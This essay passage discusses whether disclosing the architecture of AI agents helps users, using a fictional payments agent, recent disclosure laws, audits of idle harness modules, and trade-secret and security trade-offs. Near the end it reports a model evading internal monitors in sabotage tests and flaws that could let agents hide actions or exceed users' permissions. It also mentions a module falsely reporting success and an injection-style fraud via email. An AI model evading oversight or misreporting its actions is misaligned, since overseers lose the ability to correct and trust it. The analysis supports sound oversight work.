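*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) describes a file that concentrates on permissions and that both people and software can read. It has ten required sections. The central one contains rules about who may do what, to what and under which conditions. Each rule allows an action, denies it or requires escalation to a person. Other sections cover matters such as logging, performance targets and changes to the policy.

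One example governs an agent that makes bank payments in Britain. Mavračić prints three of its rules, which in shortened form are:

- *Allow* a payment of up to £2,000 to an existing payee if the identity check has passed, the risk score is below 0.70, the device is trusted and there is no sanctions match.
- *Escalate* if the risk score is 0.70 or more, if a first payment to someone is £1,000 or more, if the device isn't trusted, if the location looks wrong, or if the payee partly matches a sanctions list.
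- *Deny* if the identity check has failed, if there is a sanctions match, if the payee's account carries a flag as a "mule" (an account that criminals use to move stolen money), or if a tampering check has failed.

Some payments match none of these three rules. A £2,500 payment to a regular supplier with a clean record is too large for the first rule and gives no reason to escalate or deny. A first payment of £500 to a new supplier also matches none of them. Whether such payments go through depends on the default, which the rules don't include.

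Other payments match two rules. If a regular payee's account gets a mule flag but nothing else is wrong, the first rule allows a £100 payment and the third denies it. The payment is blocked if denials always override approvals, but it goes through if the software checks the rules in the order above and applies the first that matches.

The full card may contain further rules that close these gaps. In a passage about ethical obligations, Mavračić writes that the format allows explicit precedence, but the paper's printed definition of a rule has no field for priority. The paper also says that an accompanying program, which checks each card for errors, prevents inconsistent or incomplete policies. But the listed checks cover matters such as dates, formats and matching names, and none detects conflicting rules or a payment that no rule covers. A list of rules, even a machine-readable one, doesn't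 amount to level 3 until it includes an order and a default.

Policy Cards have no section for an agent's memory. They require a retention period, but only for logs (90 days in the payments example). It's also unclear how much of a card the software enforces. Mavračić describes gateways that block forbidden actions, but also agents that read the card and check their own compliance, which they could misjudge.

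The AI Agent Index is the only one of the three with a dedicated field for memory, where Staufer and colleagues ask what types of memory a product uses, such as short-term or long-term. Another field usefully covers which actions need approval, whether one approval covers all later actions, and whether the user can revoke it. The sample entry for Claude Code describes its memory as "Hierarchical markdown memory". An engineer would understand from this that the notes are text files in nested folders, but the studio's owner would not learn what the agent writes there or when a note disappears.

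| What a reader needs | Hazard-Aware System Card | Policy Card | AI Agent Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of parts | Essential | Links to other documents | Fields for models, inputs and tools |
| Connections | Essential, with diagrams | No section | No field |
| Which actions need approval | Optional | Essential | One field |
| Which check wins | No component | Mentioned, but no priority in the printed rule format | No field |
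| Where memory is | Optional, as part of the software list | No section | One field |
| How long memory lasts | No component | Logs only | No field |
| Changes | Log of versions and fixes | Numbered versions with sign-off | Date of latest update |
| Who fills it in | The vendor, partly by software | The organisation using the agent | Outside researchers |

Only the Index has been used in practice, though not by developers. Sidhpurwala and colleagues offer trial code and say the framework's success depends on broad adoption. Mavračić tested Policy Cards on invented scenarios in banking, medicine and defence, and lists adoption by institutions as future work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use neither format for their system cards.

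### What the law requires

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring an architectural disclosure, though not a public one. *Annex IV* lists the technical documentation that providers of high-risk AI systems must prepare. They must describe the system's architecture, including how the software components depend on one another and fit into the whole (level 2). They must also describe the measures for human oversight and any relevant changes over the system's life, and keep test reports dated and signed by the people responsible (level 5).

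The annex does not specifically require providers to describe which checks take precedence over others or what information an agent retains. Providers must describe the system's "general logic", and a regulator might expect that description to cover both, but a provider could read the phrase more narrowly.

This documentation goes to authorities and assessors. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls it a key component of the conformity assessment, the check a high-risk system must pass before going on the market. High-risk uses include recruitment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. An agent that sends invoices for a design studio probably isn't high-risk, but it might be if the studio used it to rank job applicants.

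These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them that July. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and the national bodies that would assess systems were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. According to the leasing federation Leaseurope, the new dates are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products.

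Separate duties for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, have applied since August 2, 2025, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. *Annex XII*, also on the European Commission's site, lists what a model's provider must give to companies that build the model into their own systems. It lists "architecture" with the number of parameters, so the word refers to the design of the network. The company that makes the studio's assistant would learn the maximum length of the model's input and which tools it needs to connect the model to other software, but the studio, as that company's customer, wouldn't receive anything.

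Annex XI covers the file that model providers keep for the authorities. For most models, this file also concerns the model itself. For the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, Annex XI also requires a description of the system architecture. The wording of this requirement is almost the same as in Annex IV, but it applies only "where applicable". A provider that sells a model together with a harness would struggle to argue that the requirement doesn't apply.

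The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers providers a voluntary, standard way to meet the requirements of Annexes XI and XII. Its main tool is the *Model Documentation Form*, which covers the model's architecture, training, data sources and energy use, as The Decoder reported. The form marks each item with its intended readers. Companies building on the model should get their items without having to ask. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, and national authorities get theirs only after a formal request from the AI Office. According to Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, enforcement begins one year after August 2025 for new models and two years after for those already on sale.

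American law makes more of the required information public but doesn't require developers to disclose a system's architecture. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. With each new model, they must publish a report that covers the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, among other basic facts. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and publish a general safety framework. A system card can contain the whole report. A developer might describe a permission check in the card as a safety measure, but the law doesn't require an account of how the system's parts fit together.

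SB 53 followed *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor had requested. The report named the areas where the public lacked information, such as data acquisition, safety and security practices, testing before release, and effects after release. The list is sensible for a report about models, which was the working group's brief, but it doesn't include the harness.

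New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach, requiring large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8094) would set a national transparency standard. It would cover providers of any foundation model that has more than 10 million monthly users or downloads, used more than 10^26 operations in training, or performs well at tasks that pose a significant risk to matters such as security or public health. Providers would send information to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, and publish some of it on their own websites and a central FTC site.

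Most of the required items concern training data and test results. The two most relevant to a deployed system are an overview of past edits to the model and an account of "whether and how data is collected and retained during inference", meaning while people use the model. The second might cover the notes an agent keeps about the studio, though a provider could answer it with a sentence about storing chat logs. A company whose model builds on another company's would have to link to the original disclosure and report any significant "adaptation". The bill doesn't specify whether a new harness counts as an adaptation.

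Three members of Congress introduced the bill on March 26, 2026, and it was still in committee that August, according to *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* on the bill tracker PolicySoup. If it passed, the FTC would have a year to write the rules, which would apply 90 days later. The state laws may be overridden. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* reported that the bill came after a White House proposal to do so, and that companies want one set of requirements instead of several.

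| Law | Who must disclose | To whom | Is system architecture covered? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Annex IV | Providers of high-risk systems | Authorities and assessors | Yes | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU, Annex XI | Providers of general-purpose models | AI Office and national authorities, on request | For models with systemic risk, where applicable | In force |
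| EU, Annex XII | Providers of general-purpose models | Companies building on the model | No, only the model's | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The public, with some reports to the state | No | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | The public and the state | No | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| US, H.R. 8094 | Providers of widely used, very large or risky models | The FTC and the public | No, but data retention is | Bill in committee when last reported |

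No law in the table gives the studio's owner a right to learn which check has the last word on a payment.

### A specimen disclosure

The following page describes Deskhand, a fictional agent that handles correspondence and payments for small firms. The description is mostly at level 3, with a little evidence at the end.

> Deskhand 4.2, issued November 16, 2026, replaces version 4.1. One language model proposes every action, and the harness gives it four tools: email, files, supplier records and bank payments. A second, smaller model reviews some payments. There are no other parts. The harness first blocks any payment over £2,000, a limit that overrides the owner and that only an administrator can change. It then asks the owner to approve any remaining payment that is over £250 or goes to an account that isn't in the supplier records. The owner's decision on these payments is final, and the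 request lapses if the owner doesn't reply within 24 hours. The harness sends all other payments to the reviewing model, which sees the owner's messages and the proposed payment but no emails or supplier records. The reviewing model decides whether these payments go through, and the harness blocks any that don't get a verdict within 30 seconds. Software enforces all these rules, but standing instructions, such as "ask before emailing a client", work only if the model follows them. In version 4.1, the reviewing model checked every payment and could block even those the owner had approved. Deskhand has five memory stores, and the supplier doesn't train any model on their contents. The owner writes standing instructions, which the model reads at the start of each task. The model writes notes after each task and reads them when a new task looks similar. Both the instructions and the notes last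 until the owner deletes them. The owner and the model both write supplier records, which the model reads before each payment and which last until either edits them. The harness saves past conversations, which the model can search for 90 days, and a payment log, which lasts six years and which the model never reads. In tests on November 12, the limit blocked all 400 test payments over £2,000, and the reviewing model blocked 171 of 200 fraudulent payments, up from 158 in version 4.1. Nobody has tested whether a deleted instruction survives in the notes.

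### Using the specimen

A specimen written for this purpose will do well on the questions below, and a real developer might leave out the line that matters. But no one could answer these questions from a list of test scores, even in principle, because scores record how often a system was right and not how it produced its answers.

**What should the owner examine after a wrong payment?** Suppose Deskhand pays £180 to an account that doesn't belong to the studio's printer, and the owner never received a request for approval. Under step 2, the harness requests approval to pay any account that isn't in the supplier records. If the software worked, the wrong account was already in those records, and the owner should find out who changed them and when. Asking why the reviewing model allowed the payment would help little, because the model isn't given those records and couldn't have identified the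 right account.

If a wrong payment was for £900, the owner must have approved it, so the investigation should start with what the approval request showed. If it was for £2,400, either the limit failed or an administrator had raised it. The amount helps the owner decide where to look first, but they will still need the log of the payment to find the cause.

A careful buyer could have spotted the weakness before any money went missing, though not from the reviewing model's score of 171 out of 200. The harness checks the supplier records to decide whether to ask the owner for approval, and the model can edit those records. A fraudster could email the studio, pretend to be the printer and supply new bank details. If the model believed the message and updated the record, payments of up to £250 would go to the fraudster without the owner being asked. Requiring the owner's approval for any change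 to bank details would prevent this.

**Did an update change who makes the final decision?** In version 4.2, the owner makes the final decision on a £900 payment, which the reviewing model used to make. The scores don't show this change. Going by them, version 4.2 looks like an improvement, because the reviewing model now blocks 85.5% of fraudulent payments instead of 79%.

How much this matters depends on how carefully the owner reads the requests. Suppose they catch half of the fraudulent ones, and suppose the reviewing model does equally well on payments of every size and makes its mistakes independently of the owner's. The shares of fraudulent payments that get through are then:

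| Payment | Version 4.1 | Version 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| £180, to an account in the records | 21% | 14.5% |
| £900 | 10.5% (0.5 × 0.21) | 50% |

Small payments have become somewhat safer, but larger ones have become almost five times as risky. The developer may have had a decent reason for the change, since owners dislike software that blocks payments they have just approved. A buyer can weigh that reason against the risk only if the developer reports the change. In the change-log format that Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose, the entry would name the reviewing model as an affected part. That would help, but the entry would also need to give the old and new order of the checks.

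**Can a deleted instruction still have an effect?** In the spring, the owner told Deskhand to pay the printer on the day each invoice arrives. Cash is now tight, so the owner deletes that line from the standing instructions. According to the specimen, it could still affect payments in three ways. A task that began before the deletion has already loaded the old instructions. The model may have written a note such as "owner likes the printer paid at once", which will last until the owner finds and deletes it. If the owner discussed paying the printer with Deskhand, the model can find that conversation for 90 days.

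The owner should therefore stop any running tasks, search the notes for the printer's name, and add an instruction to pay on the due date in case an old conversation turns up. The payment log will keep a record of the studio's early payments for six years, but the model never reads the log.

The specimen is less useful if the owner wants the text erased for privacy, because it doesn't mention backups and the owner can't check the claim that the supplier doesn't train on the studio's data. The owner also can't settle the original question by testing Deskhand with one invoice from the printer. The model reads a note only when a new task looks similar to an old one, so it might pay that invoice on the due date and then pay the next one, with slightly different wording, the day it arrives.

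## Whether a description of the mechanism explains behaviour

The studio's owner could work out a lot from the Deskhand page, but only by assuming that each part does what the page describes. That assumption is safe because Deskhand is fictional. In a real product, a part can run every day without affecting what the system does. If that is common, a description may give outsiders false beliefs instead of knowledge, and premise 3 is doubtful.

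### Parts that do nothing

*Real Computation or Merely Naming?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audits an open-source agent system that surrounds a language model with 25 modules. The modules have names from cognitive science, such as "theory of mind" and "causal reasoning", and the documentation presents them as capabilities.

The team first had four AI agents with read-only access to the code answer the same questions about every module: what it computes, whether it uses a real algorithm or something simpler such as a table of fixed rules, whether the result reaches any output, and what side effects it has. A result counted as reaching an output only if it could influence what the system did next or the content it returned.

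The results of 18 of the 25 modules never reached any output. The results of four more appeared only as decoration, such as a "[FIRM]" label in front of a reply. One module did real computation and then discarded the important part, and another could report success for actions it hadn't taken. The last was a 15-stage pipeline that ended in a call to the language model, but the call included none of the seven results the pipeline had computed. No module affected which step the system took next.

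The team then experimented on 11 of the modules. They wrote down numerical predictions in advance (a practice called pre-registration), changed a module's inputs or internal values, and checked whether anything else changed. Four of the results give the flavour:

| Module | What the name suggests | What the experiment found |
|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | Picks out important content and broadcasts it to the other modules | 200 different contents all produced the same score, 0.3867 |
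| Thalamic filter | Routes signals to the right place | It connects to four other modules and never called any of them |
| Hemisphere coordination | Balances two styles of processing | Five different settings all produced the same balance, 0.5 |
| Causal reasoning | Works out which of two things causes the other | It was right half the time, the same as guessing |

The thalamic filter is the most awkward case for a level 2 disclosure. A diagram with arrows from the filter to the four modules would accurately show how the programmers wired the system, and a reader would naturally conclude that signals travel along the arrows.

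A module can also fail at its stated purpose and still affect the system's behaviour. The "holographic memory" module found the right synonym no more often than chance. But whenever it stored something, it reset the random number generator that the whole program shares, which altered the results of unrelated modules. A description of the module's purpose would not have led a reader to expect this effect.

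Chen and colleagues also repaired two modules, to check that their method could distinguish a broken mechanism from a missing one. As shipped, a planning module solved one of 36 test tasks. It solved 23 after the team fixed four defects and all 36 after they fixed a fifth. The causal reasoning module had nothing comparable to repair, because nobody had written the operations that its name implies.

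These results come mainly from one system, which the team didn't claim was typical, so 18 in 25 isn't an estimate of how common idle parts are. The paper doesn't name the repository. For the 14 modules outside the experiments, the verdicts rest on code reading by AI agents, and nobody measured how consistently those agents judge. For the other 11, no experiment contradicted the reading. The team also didn't evaluate the language model at the centre of the system, and the product may work well even if all 25 modules contribute nothing.

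They examined one module of a second system, Aura, in similar depth. The module's mathematics was real, but a missing entry in a lookup table caused the live program to skip its check for chance results and give random noise a positive score.

Working harnesses can contain unnecessary modules too, not only projects that advertise a global workspace. In *SHARP*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed modules from four harnesses, all running the same open-weight model. One of them, OpenHands, answered 29.4% of questions correctly on GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, with all 27 of its removable modules in place. It answered 35.0% correctly with only three modules and 14.4% with none. An accurate list of the 27 modules would therefore have been a poor guide to which ones mattered for this test.

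But the modules included guidance on managing code changes, which is irrelevant to most such questions, and instructions on security policy, whose value a count of correct answers wouldn't reflect. Whether a part "does nothing" depends on the task and on what the tester measures.

A component's effect can also depend on the other parts. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) describes a harness with a ledger and a file of lessons from earlier work. With the ledger alone, a small model did about as well as with no harness, so someone who tested only the ledger would have concluded that it didn't help. With both, the model's score rose by 0.076 on the development tasks and 0.092 on tasks held back for the final test.

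### What happens inside the weights

Even if every part works, the box marked "model" may contain most of what a reader wants to understand. The Deskhand page gives a good deal of detail about what happens after the model proposes a payment but none about why it proposes one.

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) compared how much the model and the harness affected results on a benchmark for agents. Changing the model within one harness shifted the pass rate by up to 16.8 percentage points. Changing the harness shifted it by up to 4.9 points with GPT-5.5 and 7.2 points with Claude Opus 4.7. The comparison somewhat favours the model, because it covered 12 models but only five harnesses for GPT-5.5 and three for Opus, and a range usually widens with more entries. The weakest model also passed only 4.3% of tasks, while the harnesses were all competitive products. Still, a description of the harness alone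 would have omitted the factor that affected the results more.

A description of only the model or only the harness may not be much use. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 52,168 runs of several models in each of four harnesses. On a set of 45 software problems, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview scored higher than MiniMax M3 in Codex CLI (36.1% to 30.6%) but much lower in OpenCode (32.2% to 62.8%). It's hard to see how anyone could have predicted from a description of OpenCode that it would double MiniMax's score and slightly lower DeepSeek's. *Beyond the Model* (2026) reports a similar result for individual parts of the harness. Planning and optional skills helped, but how much they helped depended on the model.

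Jenna Burrell, who studies the social effects of algorithms, identified three reasons a system may be opaque. Its owner may keep it secret, the reader may lack the technical skill to follow it, or machine learning may work in a way, and at a scale, that even the system's builders can't understand. Disclosing the architecture addresses secrecy, and a plain-language page like Deskhand's also helps readers who can't program, but neither makes the model's weights easier to understand.

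Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, use Burrell's work to distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice when an expert may be able to understand any part of it but has no time to trace all the connections before the developer replaces it. Opacity in principle means that nobody could trace them at all, for instance because the system may rewrite its own program while running and leaves no certain record of which code ran. Wood and Rebera consider large language models opaque in both ways.

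This problem is less serious if, as Creel argues in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, an explanation doesn't have to cover everything. Creel distinguishes transparency about an algorithm, the code that carries it out, and a particular run of that code on particular hardware and data, and recommends aiming for whichever one the task requires. The Deskhand page describes the algorithm, and the payment log is evidence about a run. An owner who wants to know who changed the printer's bank details needs the log and can ignore the weights. Neither the page nor the log will show why the model treated a fraudster's email as genuine.

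Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford go further in *Seeing without knowing*, arguing against the idea that people who can see a system therefore know how it works and can govern it. They list ten limits of transparency, some of which concern understanding. For example, Google's photo app once gave pictures of Black people a racist label, and engineers with full access to the system couldn't say precisely where the fault arose. Ananny and Crawford also argue that people learn how complex systems work better by interacting with them than by looking inside. Their other points concern power. Disclosure leaves each reader to find and interpret the information, and it achieves little if nobody can make the company change anything.

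Results from Zhang and colleagues show that a fault can be visible in a system's records without explaining most of its performance. On ClawMark, a benchmark of office work spanning several simulated days, the model Kimi K2.7 scored 70.4 in OpenCode but only about 12 in both Codex CLI and Pi CLI. The team found a plausible cause in records of 400 runs in each harness. In 40.5% of the Pi runs, the model's reasoning included a statement that it was about to act, but its response then contained no action. The same fault appeared in 6.75% of the Codex runs and in none of the OpenCode runs. But within Pi and Codex, runs with the fault scored less than 1.3 points below runs without it, so the fault can't account for most of the 58-point gap.

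Ananny and Crawford argue convincingly against the claim that disclosure makes a developer accountable. Premise 3 is a weaker claim, since it requires only that outsiders learn something they wouldn't learn from tests. Ananny and Crawford recommend looking across a system instead, at how its parts and the people around it affect one another. A page on who can overrule whom is closer to that than to a description of the weights.

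### Whether testing the whole system is enough

If the description may be wrong and the model is opaque, one alternative is to test the finished product. Testers can send Deskhand fraudulent invoices and count how many it pays, without knowing how well its reviewing model works or whether it does anything at all. The count includes effects that nobody thought to describe, such as a model working badly with one harness, and testers don't have to rely on the developer's account.

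Tests can also measure how much a system's behaviour varies between attempts at the same task, which a description of its mechanism can't. Zhang and colleagues ran each task four times, and in all 76 combinations they compared, the best of the four attempts beat the average. An agent with a fixed architecture can pay the right supplier on one attempt and the wrong one on the next. Tests can also correct a reader's expectations, as OpenAI's comparison of dots with Codex did.

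This approach is weak because testers learn only about the configurations they try. Suppose an agent has ten on/off settings, which give 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, configurations. A team with time for 20 tests would cover just under 2% of them. If a disclosure shows that only three of the settings can affect payments, those three have 2<sup>3</sup>, or 8, combinations, and the team can test each one twice. It should use the remaining four tests to vary the other seven settings, in case the disclosure is wrong.

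Knowing a mechanism also helps testers choose which inputs to try. A tester who has read the Deskhand page will try payments of £249 and £251, and two payments of £1,500 to the same supplier on one afternoon. Anyone who knew that Summer Yue's agent compacted long conversations would have had a reason to repeat her trial on a large inbox.

*Trace-to-Architecture* (2026) offers some direct evidence that a known part can point to a particular failure. Its researchers built an agent for ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments. They used earlier records to define the error that each part should prevent, then removed the parts one at a time and ran 241 tasks. Removing the checks on proposed actions raised the number of tasks with the matching error from 0 to 30. Removing the memory raised the number of tasks with repeated redundant observations from 14 to 48. The researchers ran each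 reduced version only once, and they knew their own system well, so an outsider working from a page of documentation would probably do worse. Even so, the direction of the result supports premise 3.

An ordinary score can miss such effects. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, removing an "exit gate" from the harness of the smaller of two models did not lower the score on the development tasks. On the held-out tasks, it lowered the score by 0.077, and the share of runs that delivered a result fell from 88% to 73%.

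Models are also increasingly aware of when they are being tested. The outside evaluator Apollo Research, which had early access to GPT-6 Astra, concluded that this awareness made its tests less useful, according to the newsletter Transformer. Testers who know that the harness enforces the payment limit can avoid this problem by sending the harness a £2,400 request directly, without involving a model.

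### One shopping basket, two agents

Premise 3 is hardest to defend when two systems pass the same test but work differently inside, because a buyer may reasonably ask why the difference matters. Gao and colleagues describe two versions of an agent that had to choose five items of clothing and footwear that met a shopper's requirements at the lowest total price. The first version's harness included an instruction to look for cheaper alternatives. After filling the basket correctly, the agent made 26 more searches and looked up product details 26 more times, changed nothing, and eventually hit its execution limit. Without the instruction, the agent chose the same five products at the same price, checked for discounts and stopped. Both versions got full marks, but the first made 43 calls to the model, while the second made 14 and used 74% fewer tokens.

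As a defender of behavioural testing could point out, the testers should have counted the calls, and the buyer would then choose the cheaper agent without knowing anything about its design. But the count doesn't show what the extra searching was for. A buyer who has seen the instruction can guess that the first agent will do better in a shop where bargains are hard to find, and can set up such a shop to check. The guess could be wrong, since the model might hunt for bargains without being told to.

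The benchmark average does not help answer this question. Across all the shopping tasks, the agent scored 75.8% with its full set of 23 modules and 76.2% with three removed, in a single run of each task. If a buyer's purchases closely resemble those tasks, the internal difference affects only the bill. The more the purchases differ from those tasks, the more the buyer has to rely on knowing how each agent works.

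Assessments of AI consciousness are unusual because many treat internal organisation as evidence in its own right, so they can deliberately give different verdicts on two systems with the same behaviour. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, sort theories of consciousness by the level of description each treats as decisive, from outward behaviour through computation and physical causal structure to a living body and its environment. Their illustrative model gives more weight to evidence about fine-grained organisation than to surface evidence. Its results for current language models range from below 0.01 to about 0.8 depending on the assumptions, and the paper offers this range to show how sensitive the model is to them, not as an estimate. Mikeda (2026), in *When Should We Protect AI?*, worries that systems trained on human writing can imitate the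 signs of consciousness, and therefore requires architectural evidence before a system qualifies for stronger protections. For systems whose internals nobody can inspect, Mikeda suggests a cruder method that counts how much evidence there is. The 25-module audit shows a risk for assessments of consciousness, because global workspace theory is a leading theory of consciousness and an assessor who trusted the module's name would have credited the system with a feature it lacked.

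### Which claims need a test

An accurate disclosure can support claims about a system's design without any testing. Everything the owner learned from the Deskhand page about approvals, supplier records and leftover notes was about design. The page is useful even where it is false, because an owner who finds a £2,400 payment on the bank statement can show that Deskhand didn't work as described.

The claim that a part makes a difference needs an intervention, in which a tester changes that part and keeps everything else the same. For Deskhand, this could be quite simple:

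| Claim | What to change | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The limit overrides the owner | Send the harness a £2,001 payment that the owner has approved | The payment goes through |
| The reviewing model can stop small payments | Replace all its verdicts with refusals | Small payments still go through |
| Notes affect when Deskhand pays | Run the same invoices with and without a note about prompt payment | The payment dates are the same, run after run |

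Disclosure makes such tests easier to design, because testers need to know a part exists before they can switch it off. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) makes this argument for writing out a harness's modules instead of leaving them implicit in code. When the researchers added a module that explored several approaches at once, the average number of agent calls on software problems rose from 1.1 to 5.7 and the score fell from 73.0 to 71.4. However, running such a test requires the access to change the system, which most outsiders don't have.

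Even with such tests, a disclosure can't establish how often Deskhand will propose a wrong payment or whether it is safe enough for this studio. Those questions concern the whole system in use, and only repeated trials under realistic conditions can begin to answer them. It is harder still to explain why the model made a particular proposal. If it accepts a fraudster's email as genuine and rejects a very similar one two hours later, the disclosure can help the owner limit the damage, but it won't explain the difference.

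## Practical obstacles to disclosure and ways around them

A company selling a product like Deskhand could accept that a page on the product's design would help customers and still refuse to publish one. It might fear that the page would help rivals or attackers, or expect it to be out of date by the next release. It might also doubt that anyone would read the page or be able to check it. These objections all concern premise 4, that the benefits of disclosure outweigh its drawbacks.

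### Trade secrets

A good harness is worth money. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed by as much as 80 points between two harnesses, and a rival who could read the better design would save a lot of trial and error. Claude Code's annualized revenue had reached $2.5 billion by early 2026, according to AI Central's *Anthropic Goes Open Source* (2026), so Anthropic had a lot of revenue to protect.

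Yet OpenAI and Google publish the source code of Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which is level 4 disclosure, while keeping their models' weights secret. They evidently don't think rivals could ruin them by reading their permission rules. But their choice is limited evidence that other firms could safely do the same, because both companies sell access to the model that the harness calls, and a challenger has good reason to give away what the market leader sells. A small firm that builds on someone else's model may have only the harness to sell.

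On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed the full source code of Claude Code, about 512,000 lines, by releasing a version with a debugging file that led to it. Shrivastava's *Anthropic leaks source code for Claude Code again* reports that this was the second such exposure in a year. Developers copied the code to GitHub within hours. GitHub first reported processing takedown notices for a network of 8,100 repositories, but Anthropic then reduced its request to one repository and 96 copies of it, according to a PC Mag article that APH Networks reposted as *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*. By then Sigrid Jin, a developer in South Korea, had used AI tools to rewrite the core of the program in another language. Users copied that version almost 100,000 times, according to Futurism's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users' Vulgar Language*.

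Competitors certainly learned from the leak. Shrivastava cites the news site Axios's view that it gave every one of them a free engineering education but wouldn't sink Anthropic's business. Developers in China, where Anthropic doesn't allow the use of Claude, published detailed analyses of the code. The code also contained about 20 features that Anthropic had built but not released, and losing that head start may have hurt Anthropic more than exposing the existing design. But Heise's *Claude Code Leak* points out that the leak revealed the software around the models, not how the models themselves work.

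Lasting damage is hard to find. Seven months later, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in what could be the largest offering ever, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But most of the company's value presumably lies in its models, so the planned offering is weak evidence of how much value the harness lost, and Anthropic hasn't published figures that would isolate the effect.

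Rivals imitated Claude Code that spring, but not necessarily because of the leak. Barbaste and colleagues compared each harness's code in April and July and found that Codex had gained a tool for importing Claude Code sessions and settings, and that OpenHands could read Claude Code's plugin format. Customers have to know these formats to use them, so rivals could have copied them without the leak. The study's first snapshots also date from after March 31, so there is no earlier period for comparison.

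The Deskhand page reveals far less than half a million lines of code would. A rival could learn most of what is on the page by buying a subscription and trying some payments. The case for secrecy is stronger for parts that stop working once people know about them. AI Central describes one in Claude Code that inserts fake tool definitions when it detects that someone may be recording the output to train a competing model. A company could leave such a part off its page but state that it has withheld one component, that the component protects against copying, and that it can't approve or block a customer's action.

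Secrecy can also cover details that would be of little use to a rival. The leaked code showed that Claude Code searches users' messages for swearing and records a match as a sign of frustration. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, confirmed that his team tracks this on a dashboard. The developer who spotted the code said it didn't change the agent's behaviour, so outside testing would not have revealed it, which makes it a small but clear example in support of premise 3.

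Disclosure laws protect trade secrets in different ways. California's SB 53 lets a developer redact them from published documents, but the developer must describe and justify each redaction, as far as protecting the secret allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The EU AI Act requires authorities to keep the documentation they receive confidential. California's rule suits a public page better because readers learn that something is missing. Under that rule, a company that wanted to withhold the order of its payment checks would have to explain in writing why the order is a trade secret, which might be difficult.

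### Security

OpenAI says it leaves some details from its internal safeguards report out of its public system cards because they would be useful to attackers. This is a serious concern, since an attacker needs only one gap that the defender has left open, and a list of known gaps would remove the need to search for one.

Disclosure could also let a future model trained on public text learn where its own monitors are weak. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic withheld specific weaknesses in its monitoring to keep them out of search indexes and training data. The risk is plausible, since OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors during sabotage tasks when testers asked it to try.

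The standard reply comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a linguist who wrote about military ciphers, argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures a full description of it, as long as the key stays secret. A key is short and easy to replace, but an army can't redesign its cipher every time a manual is lost. Publishing a cipher also lets many people look for flaws before an enemy finds them.

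Deskhand's payment limit fits this principle well. A fraudster who knows about the limit still can't get the harness to pay £2,400. The approval threshold is riskier to disclose, because a fraudster who knows that it is £250 can ask for £240. But the developer could publish the rule and let each customer choose the figure privately, so that the figure stays secret, like a key.

The principle doesn't apply well to learned safeguards, because a classifier or a reviewing model has no key. Its mistakes are spread across millions or billions of weights, nobody can list them all, and the developer can't fix them by changing a number. Retraining may fix some errors and introduce others. Anyone who had the weights could also search for mistakes in private for as long as they liked, while someone who probes the live service risks being noticed and losing the account. Keeping the weights secret therefore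 provides real protection, even if only for a while.

But this is an argument for withholding the classifier's internals. A customer mostly needs to know where the classifier sits in the system and what the system does with its output.

| Part | What to publish | What to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | What it overrides and who can change it | The figure a particular customer has chosen |
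| Reviewing model | What it reads, what skips it, and the default if it doesn't answer | Weights, exact thresholds and cases it is known to miss |
| Written confirmation policy | Which kinds of action need approval | Possibly the exact wording |
| Monitoring | Which activity it covers and who gets the alerts | Gaps that nobody has fixed yet |

It is hard to decide whether to disclose what skips the reviewing model, because customers need that information most and attackers would want it too. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish it for their coding agents, so they seem to have decided that customers' need matters more. Whether to publish a policy's exact wording is also hard to decide. Earlier attacks on dots succeeded partly because of weak wording, so publishing the text could expose flaws sooner, which could help or harm security.

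Secrecy also doesn't fix the flaws it hides. From July 21 to August 11, 2026, a researcher from each of two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's internal monitoring, according to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. They worked on computers that stayed in the building. They found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring, and a possible way for Codex agents to get around security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI told them it had since patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't checked the fixes.

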